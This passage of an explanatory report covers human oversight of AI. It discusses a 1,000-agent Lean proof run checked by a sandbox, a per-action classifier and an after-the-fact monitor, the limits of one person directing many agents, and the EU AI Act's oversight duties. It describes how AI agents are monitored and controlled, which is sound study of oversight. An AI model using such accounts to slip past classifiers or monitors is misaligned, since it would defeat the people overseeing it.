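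Stopping a system is more disruptive at a bank than on an aircraft carrier, where a pilot who is waved off can usually try again. Suppose 20 people check the loan system and each mistakenly wants to stop it on one day in 100, independently of the others. Letting any one of them stop it would cause a needless stop on about 18% of days. Requiring two of them to agree would cut this to under 2%, but it would also delay the response to a real fault until a second person agreed.

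That delay is likely to be longer where ties are weak. Priya could quickly persuade a colleague who knows her work, but a stranger would have to start from the beginning. An AI assistant could gather the evidence for both of them, but it couldn't share the responsibility if the stop turned out to be a mistake.

### One person directing many agents

A person who directs a team of AI agents may have no colleague who has followed the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an extreme case from Anthropic, in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic had published the first such proof in September, after one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. No researcher steered the later run, in which one agent led and the other 999 helped it.

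Nobody could have read the proof as the agents wrote it. The September version ran to 13 million lines and the later one to about 1.9 million. At one line a second for eight hours a day, even the shorter version would take about 13 working weeks to read.

Software checked the agents' work instead. The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

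People still had to check that the agents were proving the right thing. Anthropic reports that in the first run, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The company then showed the proof to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said that it assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Buzzard was one of the few outsiders who knew enough to object, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he held a five-year grant to do the same job.

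Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker. Software tests can show that a payment goes through, but not whether the company should have designed its payment system differently. A proof also divides neatly into parts, but in larger software projects agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic has found that coordination gets much harder when they do, and such projects are probably harder for a person to follow too.

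When eight engineers build a payment system together, each sees some of the others' choices, so several people might notice a risky one. If a single engineer directs 50 AI agents instead, the only person who knows the project well also chose the plan and approved the work. Colleagues could still review the work, but they would have to learn the system first.

The engineer would also miss many of the questions the work raised. Martin's helper agents had instructions to ask the lead agent when a task was unclear. In a human team, a manager often learns from such questions where the plan is confusing, but a person directing agents would have to look for them in the records. Sending every question to the engineer would take too much time. If each of the 50 agents asked two questions a day and each took five minutes to answer, the engineer would spend more than eight hours a day answering them.

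Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes some remedies the company uses. People and agents work in shared threads that colleagues can read, and a written roster records who is responsible for what. People review an agent's work closely at first and give it more freedom as it proves reliable. Some teams limit how much agents do in a day so that people can keep up with reviewing and maintain their own skills.

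Shared threads would help most with the lack of informed colleagues, since another engineer could read how a decision was made, if they had the time. The company also advises putting as much as possible in writing, because for an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist". But people may be slower to raise a half-formed doubt if the whole company can search for it.

Some teams at Anthropic have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages deserve a person's attention. This saves time, but if the agent wrongly filters out a warning, the person may never learn about it. The article is a company's account of how to use a product it sells, and it gives no figures on how many errors these teams catch.

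### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers how providers design the system and Article 26 covers what deployers do with it. Priya's bank would be a deployer, because the Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, including the July 2026 changes.

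| | What the articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training | What the training covers and how experienced overseers must be |
| Staffing | Overseers must have "the necessary support" | How many overseers there are and how long they have for each decision |
| Second opinion | Two people must separately confirm a biometric identification | Whether overseers of other systems have anyone to consult |
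| Reporting | Deployers must report risks to the provider or distributor and the authorities | How an employee raises a concern inside the organisation |
| Stopping | Overseers must have the necessary authority and be able to interrupt the system; deployers must suspend its use if it presents a risk | Whether colleagues can demand a stop if the overseer doesn't |

The duties therefore clearly cover training, but they cover staffing and peer support only through the word "support", which a regulator could reasonably read to include enough time and an experienced colleague to ask. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The bank could argue that it complies by giving Priya a course, a stop button and the authority to use it, even if she works alone.

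The rule on biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, is the only one of these duties that explicitly requires a second person, and the two must check each match separately. If each of two officers would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second officer sees the first one's verdict and copies it without looking half the time, the figure rises to 5.5%. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

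Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. This duty to inform is weaker than the duty to consult that the works council at the German call centre had obtained.

A separate duty to train staff has become weaker. Article 4, which covers AI systems in general, used to require organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee a particular level for any individual. The regulation explains that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

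Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The regulation sets these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** at the latest for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began to apply.

Other systems already in use on the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. If Priya's bank installed its loan system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the duties might never apply to it.

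The technical standards meant to help companies comply are also late. Only one, on quality management at AI providers, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission also has to publish guidelines on applying both articles, and could use them to explain that "necessary support" includes time to investigate a doubtful decision and a colleague who knows the work well enough to discuss it.
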